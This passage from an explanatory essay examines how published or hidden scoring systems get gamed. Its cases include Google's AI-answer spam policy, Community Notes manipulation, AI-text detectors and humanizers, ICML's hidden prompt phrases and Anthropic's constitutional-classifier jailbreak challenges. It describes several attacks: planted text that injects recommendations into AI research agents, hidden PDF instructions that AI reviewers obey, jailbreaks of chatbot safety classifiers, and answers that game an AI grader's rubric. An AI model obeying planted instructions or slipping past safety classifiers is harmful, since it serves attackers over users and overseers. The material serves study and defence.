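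Within Europe, Google may instead treat the third-party pages as separate from the main site and rank them independently. This resembles the later version of Penguin, because the pages lose the benefit of the main site's reputation but aren't penalized. Researchers could now compare how the same pages rank inside and outside Europe. They would learn how two ways of enforcing a rule differ, but little about secrecy, because Google reviews sites by the same published factors everywhere.

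### Influencing AI-generated answers

Google also answers many searches with text that a language model writes based on web pages. Companies that sell generative engine optimisation (GEO) promise to get brands mentioned in these answers. Traditional search spam has to attract a visitor to a page, but as *GEOHunter* points out, a page aimed at a language model doesn't need human readers.

thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Google ai search spam policy* (2026) describes how a BBC journalist used tricks of this sort to have Google's AI results name him the best hot-dog-eating technology journalist. Common methods include publishing biased "best of" lists and planting instructions that tell a model to remember a website as an authority. The journalist's claim probably faced little competition, so it may have been much easier to promote than a brand of headphones.

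A Cornell Tech preprint suggests that the problem extends to more serious subjects. According to Truelogic's *Google Extends Spam Enforcement to AI-Generated Answers; Cornell Research Reveals Detection Challenge* (2026), the preprint found that 13 words of planted text could insert a recommendation into 38% to 51% of sessions with AI research agents. It identified no reliable defence that didn't also make the results worse. Truelogic is a marketing company describing unreviewed work, and research agents may be easier or harder to fool than Google's own summaries. If the figures are right, though, planting text takes far less effort than building a network of websites.

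On 15 May 2026, Google extended the definition of spam in its policies to include attempts to manipulate AI responses. The old definition, which Search Engine Land quotes, mentioned only deceiving users and trying to rank highly. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) describes the change as a clarification that applies existing rules to AI answers.

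The penalties are the same as for other spam, so an offending site may rank lower or disappear from the results. That should work against a spammer's own website, but it is less suitable when somebody plants a sentence on a popular forum, because removing the forum would also remove its useful content.

### What EU law requires search engines to disclose

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* requires search engines to publish a plain-language description of the main parameters that determine ranking, including their relative importance. The description must be easy to find and up to date, and it must give businesses an adequate understanding of whether, how and to what extent the ranking takes account of a website's design. The regulation has applied since July 2020. The Commission has published guidelines on it, which are not legally binding, according to EUbusiness.

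This goes further than Cofone and Strandburg's compromise because it includes some information about weights. The lawmakers expected businesses to respond by improving how they present their products, which would make the disclosure useful even though it changes behaviour.

Under Article 5(6), search engines don't have to disclose their algorithms, or any information that would "with reasonable certainty" enable people to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating the results. According to the regulation's introduction, a company's commercial interests can never justify refusing to disclose the main parameters. The Colombian planning department's argument that people might falsify their answers would probably not meet the "reasonable certainty" standard.

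There is rarely enough evidence to be reasonably certain either way. A search engine could show that spammers manufacture links, but spammers already know that links matter. It would be much harder to show how much more harm would come from publishing the importance of links relative to clicks.

The regulation may not last much longer. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* explains that the Commission's Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify EU digital law, would repeal it on the grounds that the DMA and the Digital Services Act have superseded it. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their position includes the repeal, but the European Parliament must also agree before it can take effect. Göhsl (2026) points out in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its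 Digital Omnibus* that the DMA relies on the regulation for its definition of a search engine, and argues that lawmakers would have to renegotiate the DMA first.

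## Community Notes, a scoring rule published in full

X (formerly Twitter) took the opposite approach to Google with Community Notes, its system for adding corrections and context to posts. Volunteers write short notes, usually with links to sources, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". An algorithm uses the ratings to select the notes that everyone sees. X publishes the algorithm's code and, after 48 hours, the notes and ratings, so anyone can recalculate the scores.

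Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, and an early version scored notes by simple majority. *Birdwatch* (2022) describes the replacement, a "bridging" algorithm that scores notes by agreement between people who usually disagree. Meta now uses a version of this algorithm.

### How the algorithm scores a note

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The algorithm tries to explain each rating as a sum:

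rating ≈ μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is an average for all ratings, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. The viewpoints of the rater and the note, f_u and f_n, are positions on a single line that usually corresponds to political orientation. The algorithm estimates these positions from the ratings alone by finding the values that fit best, with a penalty for large values, so raters who keep disagreeing about the same notes end up far apart.

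When a rater and a note share a viewpoint, f_u × f_n is positive and accounts for some of the rater's approval. The algorithm also penalizes i_n five times as heavily as the viewpoints, so it attributes much of any one-sided support to shared opinions. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains that a note can appear only if i_n is above a threshold, typically 0.40. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds that f_n must be between −0.5 and 0.5.

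Suppose μ is 0.17, as in the real data, all raters are equally generous (i_u = 0), and each has a viewpoint of either +0.5 or −0.5. With those values fixed, the formula and its penalties give these results:

| Ratings | Helpfulness (i_n) | Viewpoint (f_n) | Passes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 "helpful" from the + side | 0.35 | 0.86 | No |
| 5 "helpful" from the + side, 5 "not helpful" from the − side | 0.29 | 0.89 | No |
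| 5 "helpful" from each side | 0.72 | 0 | Yes |
| 10 "helpful" from the + side, 1 from the − side | 0.60 | 0.33 | Yes |

The first note would stay below 0.40 even with a thousand approving raters from the + side, but a single supporter from the other side would lift it above that. X separately requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side, so the real system would reject the note in the last row.

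### What one side can do alone

Because the algorithm requires agreement between the two sides, each side has something close to a veto. A group whose members all vote the same way can't get a note published, but it can stop one from appearing. If ten more raters from the + side rated the third note "not helpful", its score would fall from 0.72 to just under 0.40.

According to *Get Noted* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025), a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers asked them in March 2025 to rate a note as not helpful. The note corrected a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy that the channel's owner had posted on X. It had been rated helpful about three hours after it was proposed, and lost that status after about 24 hours. This doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, since other people could also rate the note. The reporters found at least twenty similar appeals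 by this channel and another, none of which required any knowledge of the scoring formula.

Truong and colleagues tested this kind of suppression by running X's code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 people. When 20% of raters voted against every helpful note from one side, almost none of those notes appeared, while the other side's notes were unaffected. As few as 5% of raters could be enough, depending on how polarised the raters were and which notes they chose to rate.

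The algorithm ignores raters whose judgements match the outcome less than two thirds of the time. In the simulations, this filter stopped working once about 12% of raters were voting against helpful notes of every kind, because those raters had changed the outcomes that the filter compared their votes with.

About 1.15 million people had rated notes by June 2025, so 5% would be roughly 58,000 accounts, though fewer might be enough if many raters are inactive. Suppressing a whole side's notes is much harder than suppressing one note just above the threshold.

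### Faking agreement

To get a bad note published, a group needs accounts that appear to disagree with each other. Selvam and colleagues describe a two-stage attack in which the accounts first rate other notes in ways that make their viewpoints appear different, then all rate the target note as helpful. A group that knows the formula can work out which voting records it needs, but it still has to build them. The Colombian officials who learned the SISBEN formula, by contrast, only had to type different answers.

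Selvam and colleagues simulated the first stage with 100 accounts that rated 100 notes each. A model predicted from a note's text how the algorithm would score it, and the accounts voted accordingly. The accounts' resulting viewpoints ranged from −0.4 to 0.4, which covers much of the range of real raters.

The researchers calculated how many extra ratings would push real notes over the threshold. Fewer than ten would have been enough for up to 10.7% of notes that had at least ten ratings and scored below the median, if viewpoints could range from −1 to 1. With the range that the simulated accounts achieved, the figure was 7.0%. Notes close to the threshold were much more vulnerable, and notes that raters had clearly rejected were safe from an attack of this size.

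They estimate that manipulating one note would cost about $30, nearly all of it for phone plans, because every account needs a verified phone number. A political campaign or a company trying to protect its reputation could easily afford that. Manipulators could reuse the accounts, but accounts that keep voting together are easier to detect.

The researchers, four of whom work for X, tested only the central formula. X also looks for suspicious patterns of joint voting and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. These safeguards would make the attack harder, particularly on a large scale. The simulation also assumes that nobody else rates the note after the attack, but a note shown under a popular post attracts more ratings and may lose its status.

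X added another safeguard because of this research. It now calculates a second score using only ratings it has asked contributors for, and doesn't show a note if the two scores differ too much. Attackers can't choose whom X asks, so if X asked a random 1% of raters, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost to about $3,000 per note. The random sample resembles the replaceable key in Kerckhoffs's principle, since X can publish the method and draw a new sample for each note. Selvam and colleagues don't measure how much manipulation the safeguard has prevented.

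The 48-hour delay in publishing ratings also makes it harder to adjust an attack in progress. However, X now gives the operators of successful AI note writers live counts of the ratings on their own notes, divided into three groups by the raters' viewpoints. Someone who earned that access could see which side's support a note still lacked.

### Missing and late notes

Requiring agreement keeps many notes from appearing. By January 2025 volunteers had written about 1.85 million notes. Raters had found 7.9% helpful and 4.0% unhelpful, and the other 88.1% still needed more ratings. Fortune (2025) reports that researchers warn the system works best on topics that already have broad consensus.

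Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, find that 54% of undecided notes have fewer than the ten ratings a note effectively needs to appear. The other 46% have enough ratings but not enough agreement. Many of those may be poor notes, so it would be wrong to count them all as good notes blocked by efforts to prevent gaming.

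The simulations by Truong and colleagues suggest that the algorithm misses helpful notes even when every rater is honest. It missed only 1.3% of them when every rater rated every note, but more than 40% in most tests with ratings as sparse as on X.

Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours before a note appears, by which time most people who will see a post have probably seen it. Purnell's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) reports a median time to a verdict of 6.3 hours for notes written by people between September 2025 and March 2026. The two figures cover different periods, and a few very slow notes can raise an average a lot without affecting the median. Some of the delay is deliberate, because X holds back notes that have only just qualified while it collects more ratings.

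### X's published ranking code

X has also published code for the algorithm that chooses which posts people see. The first release, in March 2023, contained hundreds of hand-made features. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, noted that the code could double the score of a paying subscriber's post among people who didn't follow the subscriber and quadruple it among people who did.

A researcher, Federico Andres Lois, read the code and found that a group could damage an account's reputation score by coordinating to block, mute, report and unfollow it. Dark Reading's *Twitter 'Shadow Ban' Bug Gets Official CVE* explains that this would make the account's posts appear less often in recommendations. The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists the problem as *CVE-2023-29218* and says that attackers exploited it in March and April 2023. Twitter disputed that it was a security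 flaw and said it had deliberately allowed these signals to affect ranking.

The database entry doesn't include how many accounts were affected or how much reach they lost. It is also weak evidence that publication caused the attacks. Twitter released the code on 31 March, so most attacks in March would have come before that, and people who want to silence an account can guess that reporting it might help. Publication did let an outsider explain the weakness publicly.

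The 2023 release was much less complete than the one for Community Notes. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that it omitted the trained models, which generally can't be released for privacy reasons. Without them, outsiders could read many of the rules but couldn't recalculate a post's real ranking. The institute also notes that understanding how users and the algorithm affect each other would require experiments.

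In January 2026, X published a new version of its algorithm, based on the design of its Grok language model. PPC Land quotes Elon Musk's promise to repeat the release every four weeks with notes on the changes. According to helloai's guide, *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, another release followed on 15 May. The new system learns from data most of what the old one had in hand-written rules, so reading the code probably gives fewer direct instructions for gaming it. The guide is written for people who want more attention on X, which shows demand for such instructions but not whether they work.

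### Notes written by AI

In September 2025, X began to accept notes from AI writers, which anyone can build and connect. X labels these notes and leaves the rating to human volunteers. Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that one AI account had written 1,143 notes by mid-November, more than any other contributor over the same period. Between September and March, AI writers produced 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of visible notes. Indicator found that eight AI writers wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

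Indicator describes this as power passing to a small group of hobbyists and researchers. But in June, according to Miller and colleagues, X's own Community Writer produced 52% of the notes that appeared. It used only 22% of raters' votes, which helps with the shortage of raters. By September 2026, all writers together were producing 86% more helpful notes per day than a year earlier.

X's note writer works partly by predicting what raters will like. One model picks posts that are likely to receive a helpful note, two others draft several versions, and further models trained on past ratings reject the weaker ones. This is similar to training a language model against a reward model. It counts as gaming if raters reward notes for sounding convincing rather than for being right.

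*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), the best comparison so far, ran its own AI writer for three months and used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written about the same posts. Raters across the political spectrum preferred the AI notes, which suggests the notes weren't succeeding by appealing to one side but doesn't show that they were more accurate. Purnell found that raters praised AI notes for being direct, well sourced and neutral in tone, and most often criticised them for being unnecessary. A language model can easily sound direct and neutral even when wrong, although raters can check its sources.

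X limits low-quality AI notes with an entry test and a quota. A new AI writer must submit 50 trial notes. At least 95% of them must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a check for abuse. Another model then judges whether enough of the notes address the claims in the post without adding opinions. After that, the daily limit depends on the writer's hit rate, which is the number of helpful notes minus unhelpful ones, divided by all its notes that count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

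The hit rate gives writers a reason to delete notes that are getting poor ratings. Suppose a writer has 100 notes, of which raters find 15 helpful and 10 unhelpful, so its hit rate is (15 − 10)/100, or 5%. If the writer deletes those 10 notes before raters reach a verdict, X still includes them in the total but no longer seems to subtract them from the helpful ones, so the hit rate rises to 15%. The Community Writer checks its notes every minute and can delete one after three ratings, while an unhelpful verdict effectively requires five. Miller and colleagues present deletion as a way to save raters' time, and it does that too.

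X has also published the Community Writer's code and prompts, which show that one of its models receives a list of the sources users suggest most often when they request a note. A coordinated group could try to promote a misleading source by suggesting it in many requests, much as companies plant text for Google's AI answers to repeat. But the Community Writer might reject the source, and human raters would still have to approve any note based on it.

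## Detectors of AI-written text

X labels Community Notes submitted by AI writers, but teachers usually have no such label on the essays they mark. Some companies sell detectors that estimate from the wording whether a language model wrote a text. Others sell "humanizers", which rewrite AI text so that detectors will classify it as human. A few sell both. Constantin (2026), in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point*, reports that Grammarly offers teachers a tool that checks a document's history for signs of AI, and that the same app can rewrite phrases that might set off a detector.

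### What detectors measure

Some detectors measure how predictable a text's words are. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and perplexity measures how surprising the words are on average. If the model gives every word a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their writing tends to have low perplexity. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested three detectors in June 2026 and describes one of them, GPTZero, as relying on perplexity and on how much it varies across a text. Binoculars, an open-source detector, combines the probabilities from two language models (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*).

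Like spam filters, Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Developers typically collect human writing from before 2022, because AI text was rare then, and ask language models to rewrite it. This gives them human and AI versions of the same content.

A detector's score depends on wording and serves as a proxy for authorship. It can't distinguish a student who worked out an argument and asked a model to tidy the English from one who asked the model for the whole essay.

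### Four detectors and one humanizer

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and on matching passages from each of four language models. They also ran every AI passage through a humanizer called StealthGPT. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across kinds of text and, for AI text, across models.

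| Detector | Human text flagged | AI text missed | AI text missed after StealthGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 2–21% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 26–77% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 31–78% | 0.5–51% | 15–95% |

OpenAI trained the RoBERTa detector to recognise GPT-2, a much older model, and the detector flags too much human writing to be useful now. The rates before rewriting make all four detectors look better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas used the test passages to pick the best threshold for each kind of text. With a threshold of 0.5 for every kind of text, Originality.ai missed 37% of the text written by Claude Opus 4, while Pangram missed about 2%.

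A school that cares most about false accusations might reject any detector that flags more than 0.5% of human writing. Pangram could meet that limit while missing less than 0.4% of the AI text. GPTZero could meet it only by flagging nothing, because it gave about 0.7% of the human passages scores as high as those of the AI text.

Humanizing can also make the text worse. Jabarian and Imas give the example of a news story about a failed bill in North Dakota, where the humanized version attributes the failure to a "recent court loss" that the AI original didn't mention. A student who submits a humanized essay may get past the detector but still lose marks for changes like this.

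### Using a detector's answers to beat it

A public detector gives anyone who submits a text the kind of feedback that Lowd and Meek's attackers needed. Facebook hides or delays its response to suspected phishing, but a detector's operator can't easily do the same because customers are paying for the answer.

In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) used a coding agent to automate the search for an exploit. The agent wrote instructions for rewriting AI text, saw how the detector classified the results, and revised the instructions until the rewritten text consistently passed. The researchers used abstracts of scientific papers and checked that the rewrites generally kept the content. The detector Pangram caught 96% of ordinary AI abstracts but only 27% of the disguised ones. The instructions were reusable, so anyone who had them could disguise another abstract without repeating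 the search.

Evaders can sometimes succeed without any feedback, though apparently less often than with it. Epoch AI showed three recent language models five passages by a particular author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%, whereas each missed at most 1% of the text that the same models wrote from a simple prompt. For imitations of scientific writing, the detectors missed between 24% and 29%. In the other experiment, which allowed feedback, 73% of abstracts got past Pangram, but the two tests used different models and texts, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much feedback helps.

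The commercial humanizer Undetectable AI did even better. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) used it on AI versions of published abstracts, and Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96% of them. A year earlier, Pangram had missed at most 5% of the text from another humanizer, StealthGPT. The two studies used different versions of Pangram and different kinds of text as well as different humanizers, so they don't show that Pangram got worse. But a detector's success against one humanizer is a poor guide to how it will do against another.

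### Turnitin's patches

Many universities check students' work with Turnitin. The release notes in Turnitin's *AI writing detection model* give the dates of its patches.

| Date | Change to the English detector |
| --- | --- |
| 6 December 2023 | Detects AI text reworded by a paraphrasing tool |
| 16 July 2024 | Reports paraphrased text separately and stops showing scores from 1% to 19% |
| 27 August 2025 | Detects AI text altered by "bypassers", Turnitin's word for humanizers |
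| 14 October 2025 | Catches more AI text |
| 12 February 2026 | Catches more AI text |

Turnitin's August patch for humanizers came nearly 21 months after its patch for paraphrasing tools. The next update followed 7 weeks later, in October, and another came 17 weeks after that, in February. Turnitin doesn't say what prompted each update or how much AI text it was missing beforehand, so these intervals can't be treated as recovery times. It describes the October and February updates in the same words, as improving recall (the share of AI text caught) while keeping false positives low. Jabarian and Imas, Epoch AI, and Karr and colleagues all left Turnitin out of their tests, so their results can't show whether the August patch worked or how long it remained effective.

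The patches can also affect honest students. A bug in the December 2023 update let Turnitin score documents of under 300 words, which the company considers too short for reliable results. Turnitin fixed it nine days later. University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) warned staff that a student's score might change if an update came between the draft and the final submission. The new score could catch a student who had adjusted the draft to pass the old detector, but it could also falsely flag an honest student whose draft had passed.

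Findings by Ren and colleagues give a rough measure of how long Pangram took to adapt to a new model. They found that when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, Pangram classified only 34% of the model's abstracts as written or assisted by AI. Detection improved significantly after Pangram released a new version in May. During those two months, the new model's unfamiliar style was enough to lower detection without any deliberate disguise. However, Pangram reported detecting 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text at about the same time. Ren and colleagues suggest that their texts may have differed from Pangram's in length or in other ways.

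### Detectors that adapt in use

Retraining an ordinary detector requires labelled examples, but a company that receives a text from a customer doesn't know whether a person or an AI wrote it. Ren and colleagues therefore built a detector that learns from unlabelled submissions, an approach called test-time adaptation. Given a collection of text known to be human and a batch of new submissions, the detector searches for a rule that accepts the known human text and rejects as much of the batch as possible.

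Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of the known human sentences but in 21% of the submissions. If the honest submissions resemble the known human text, at least 20% of the batch must have come from another source. The detector can estimate this without examples of the humanizer's output. This method works because many people use the same few tools, which leave similar traces in everything they rewrite.

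The adaptive detector caught 93.3% of the disguised text, while Pangram caught 27%. Pangram was at a disadvantage because the attack was designed to evade it and it couldn't learn from a batch of the disguised text. But Pangram classified whole abstracts, while the adaptive detector had only single sentences to classify.

A three-round contest compares the adaptive detector more fairly with an ordinary detector built on the same small language model. In each round, the coding agent looked for new instructions that would beat the latest version of a detector. The researchers retrained the ordinary detector on the disguised text from earlier rounds, but in the last round it caught only 49.2% of the new text, while the adaptive detector caught 99%. The agent needed more attempts to beat the detectors in later rounds, so retraining made the search harder, an effect that the simple formula for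 rotation leaves out.

The agent could also evade the adaptive detector as long as the detector's batch of submissions stayed the same. The detector recovered when it received a new batch that included text disguised with the latest method. A relatively small amount of this text was enough, but a service that has to answer immediately would still miss the first few users of a new humanizer. Someone who rewrites an essay by hand in their own way may leave no shared pattern for the detector to find.

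The adaptive detector also makes too many mistakes for a teacher to act on a single flagged sentence alone. In the last round its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of AI text caught and the share of human text accepted, was 94.4%. Since it caught 99% of the AI text, it must have wrongly flagged about 10% of the human sentences. The ordinary detector did about as badly, so adaptation doesn't seem to be the cause. Combining the results for many sentences might reduce the errors.

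There is also a limit that no detector can overcome. Ren and colleagues show that balanced accuracy can't exceed

(1 + TV)/2,

where TV is the total variation distance between human and AI writing. It is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.4, even a perfect method would be right only 70% of the time. For now the distance seems to be large, because detectors trained on the right examples could separate the two almost perfectly, even from one sentence. Raghavan told Zewe, who writes for MIT News, that it isn't clear whether the problem will remain solvable.

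### What errors cost honest writers

Karr and colleagues collected 642 abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, published in 2013–15 and 2023–25. They had a language model polish each abstract and write a new one from the article. Neither of the two detectors they tested flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013–15.

| Version of the abstract | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
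| --- | --- | --- |
| Published original | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Polished by AI | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Written by AI from the article | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| All AI versions after humanizing | 3.4% | 3.9% |

Someone who openly uses AI to polish their own work is therefore much more likely to be flagged than someone who has AI write the text and then humanizes it. But the polishing in this experiment went beyond correcting grammar. The model was told to make at least some changes, improve the prose and make it sound more human, which many teachers might not allow. The 80% figure probably overstates the risk to a student who uses AI only to fix mistakes.

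The flags on recent originals are harder to interpret. Some of the authors had probably used AI, which would explain why the rate was zero for the older papers. But human writing also changes over time. Ren and colleagues trained a detector on human abstracts from 2010 and found that it accepted 86% of human sentences from that year but only 73% from 2020, before language models were in wide use. Pangram seems to have been less affected by this so far, but verified human writing from after 2022 is expensive to obtain.

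Pangram flagged 2% of recent chemistry abstracts and 27% of those in theology. Texts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher, and humanizing reduced both. A university that applies one threshold to every department may therefore accuse theology students far more often than chemistry students who use AI just as much.

Humanizers make a detector's flags less reliable even if its false positive rate stays the same. Suppose students submit 9,000 essays they wrote themselves and 1,000 written by AI, and the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of the student-written essays, or 45. If it catches 98% of the AI essays, about 4% of its flags are wrong. If students run every AI essay through a humanizer and the detector catches only 4% of them, it flags 40 AI essays and the same 45 student-written ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

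Turnitin tells teachers not to take action against a student based on a score alone. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts and revision histories and asking students to explain their work. But students can fake a revision history. Constantin describes "autotypers", which type a finished essay into a document over several hours, with fake typos and deletions. An explanation in person is harder to fake, but it takes far more of a teacher's time.

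### Wikipedia's public list

Wikipedia's editors look for AI text themselves. A group of volunteers maintains a public guide, "Signs of AI writing", which lists patterns such as vague attributions, promotional words like "breathtaking" and leftover chatbot phrases like "I hope this helps!" On 17 January 2026 the entrepreneur Siqi Chen released Humanizer, a set of instructions that tells the AI model Claude to avoid 24 of these patterns.

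Roth (2026), in *This plugin uses Wikipedia's AI-spotting guide*, reports that Chen made the tool by feeding Wikipedia's list of AI tells to Claude. Chen's documentation, *Humanizer*, also credits the guide, and Edwards (2026), in *Wikipedia volunteers spent years cataloging AI tells*, quotes him calling it "really handy" that Wikipedia had compiled the list.

More than 1,600 people bookmarked Humanizer on the code-sharing site GitHub within two days, and another AI assistant, Hermes Agent, now installs it by default. Neither fact shows how much text written with Humanizer gets past Wikipedia's editors. Some of its edits may improve an article, since removing promotional language makes the text better whoever wrote it. But an invented source would remain, and editors would have fewer clues that they should check it.

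Publishing the guide saved Chen the work of finding out what editors look for. It could also make later changes to the guide quicker to counter, because any sign the editors add can go straight into the instructions. But the editors could hardly have kept the guide secret, since it is meant to help any volunteer recognise AI text.

### ICML's hidden phrases

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) chose its own sign for detecting AI-written reviews. For its 2026 conference, it assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that allowed limited use. Everyone under the ban had either chosen it or agreed to accept either policy.

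*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), a blog post by the organisers, describes what they did next. For each submitted paper, they drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000. They then added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. A person checked every review that this method flagged.

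ICML's organisers found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had broken the ban on using AI. They deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, whose designated reviewers had broken the ban. They also removed from the reviewer pool 51 people who had used AI in more than half of their reviews.

The method was publicly known for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues say it was easy to get around and may have caught only the most careless reviewers, who gave the PDF to a language model and pasted in its answer. Even these reviewers could go undetected if the model didn't follow the instruction, although most models followed it more than 80% of the time in tests before the submission deadline. The number of violations was therefore probably higher than 795, but there is no way to tell by how much.

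A random phrase can remain useful after the method is known because knowing the method doesn't reveal which phrases belong to a particular paper. A reviewer who discovers the phrases for one paper learns nothing about those for the next, and the organisers can easily draw new ones. Wikipedia's signs of AI writing, by contrast, are the same for every article, so anyone who wants to avoid them can use the same list.

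The phrases meet only one of Carlini and colleagues' two conditions for a legitimate secret. They are easy to replace, but anyone who has the PDF can look for them. Because the phrases are random, sharing them is useless, but people could share a tool that removes hidden instructions from PDFs, which would defeat every pair of phrases at once.

Random phrases also protect honest reviewers better than a general detector does. If an honest review contains 20 of the 170,000 phrases, the chance that ICML drew two of those 20 for that paper is about 1 in 76 million. With roughly 80,000 reviews, the expected number of false matches is about 0.001, whereas a detector that wrongly flagged 0.5% of honest reviews would flag about 400. The calculation depends on how the organisers drew the phrases, so it stays valid even if people start to write differently, for example more like chatbots.

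ICML rejected an offender's whole paper, so co-authors lost their submission even if they had followed the rules and knew nothing about the review. In The Transmitter (2026), one critic, Atito, calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" and thinks reviewers get too much blame for the wider problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, replies that the method is workable and that researchers overwhelmingly supported it.

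## Safety classifiers on AI chatbots

Safety classifiers on AI chatbots look for questions and answers that could help somebody do serious harm, such as making a chemical weapon. Users learn the classifiers' verdicts by seeing which requests the chatbot refuses. A prompt that gets a harmful answer despite the safeguards is called a jailbreak. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous subject.

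### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, bases its classifiers on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, the constitution described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals.

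A language model without safety training writes harmful and harmless questions and answers. The researchers translate and rephrase these, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, then train two classifiers on the results. One classifier checks the user's message, and the other rescores the chatbot's answer after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. To cover a new danger, the developer can add a rule and generate new examples.

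The first version of the classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. For the next version, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model. With these classifiers screening for chemical weapons, Claude refused more than 95% of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% without them. Claude needed 23.7% more computation with the classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that could be due to chance.

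### A paid exercise and a public challenge

Anthropic has repeatedly invited outsiders to attack these classifiers, a practice known as red-teaming. One bug bounty offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that made the strict early version answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the results of a public challenge that ran from 3 to 10 February 2025.

| | Paid exercise | Public challenge |
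| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants counted | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

In the paid exercise, an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. None of the 113 reports contained qualifying answers to all ten questions. One initially seemed to, but only because a bug let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

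Another language model graded the answers against a rubric, and many of the best reports gamed the rubric. For example, an answer could collect points just by being very long. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the grading was easier to beat than the classifiers, so some answers counted as successes were probably not very useful to an attacker.

No one got answers to all eight questions in the first five days of the public challenge. Four participants did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic announced the cash prizes only on the third day, so participants might have succeeded sooner if it had offered the money from the start. Participants also had an advantage over real attackers, because they could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough.

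Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged during the week of the challenge, so the challenge measured the time to a first exploit but not how long attackers would need to find another after a patch. Rewards averaged about $20 an hour in the paid exercise and $15 in the challenge, and an attacker with more to gain might search for much longer.

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, arguing that a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert can't easily tell when an answer is wrong. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, they would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. But the chances probably aren't independent, since a method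 that works on one question may well work on similar ones. An attacker can also try several methods.

### Public rules and a hidden classifier

Sharma and colleagues published the rules and described the system's design to the paid participants, but withheld some details for security. Attackers gain little from the rules, because anyone could guess that they forbid explaining how to make nerve gas. The rules describe what Anthropic wants to prevent, and the classifier's score is a proxy for it. To game the score, an attacker has to find harmful text that the classifier rates as harmless, and the rules don't show where to look. The formula given to Colombian officials was much more useful to cheats because it showed exactly which answers to change.

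Neither the paid exercise nor the public challenge compared the hidden classifier with a published one, so they can't show how much protection secrecy adds. Secrecy doesn't stop people from learning through trial and error. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American policy institute CNAS, describes an automated attack, developed by the UK's AI Security Institute in February 2026, that needs only a chatbot's responses. In April, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

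Repeated attempts can reveal an attacker, though. Anthropic suggests monitoring users who keep setting off the classifiers. This would make each query riskier than in Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters, at least for an attacker without many accounts.

### A cheaper design in 2026

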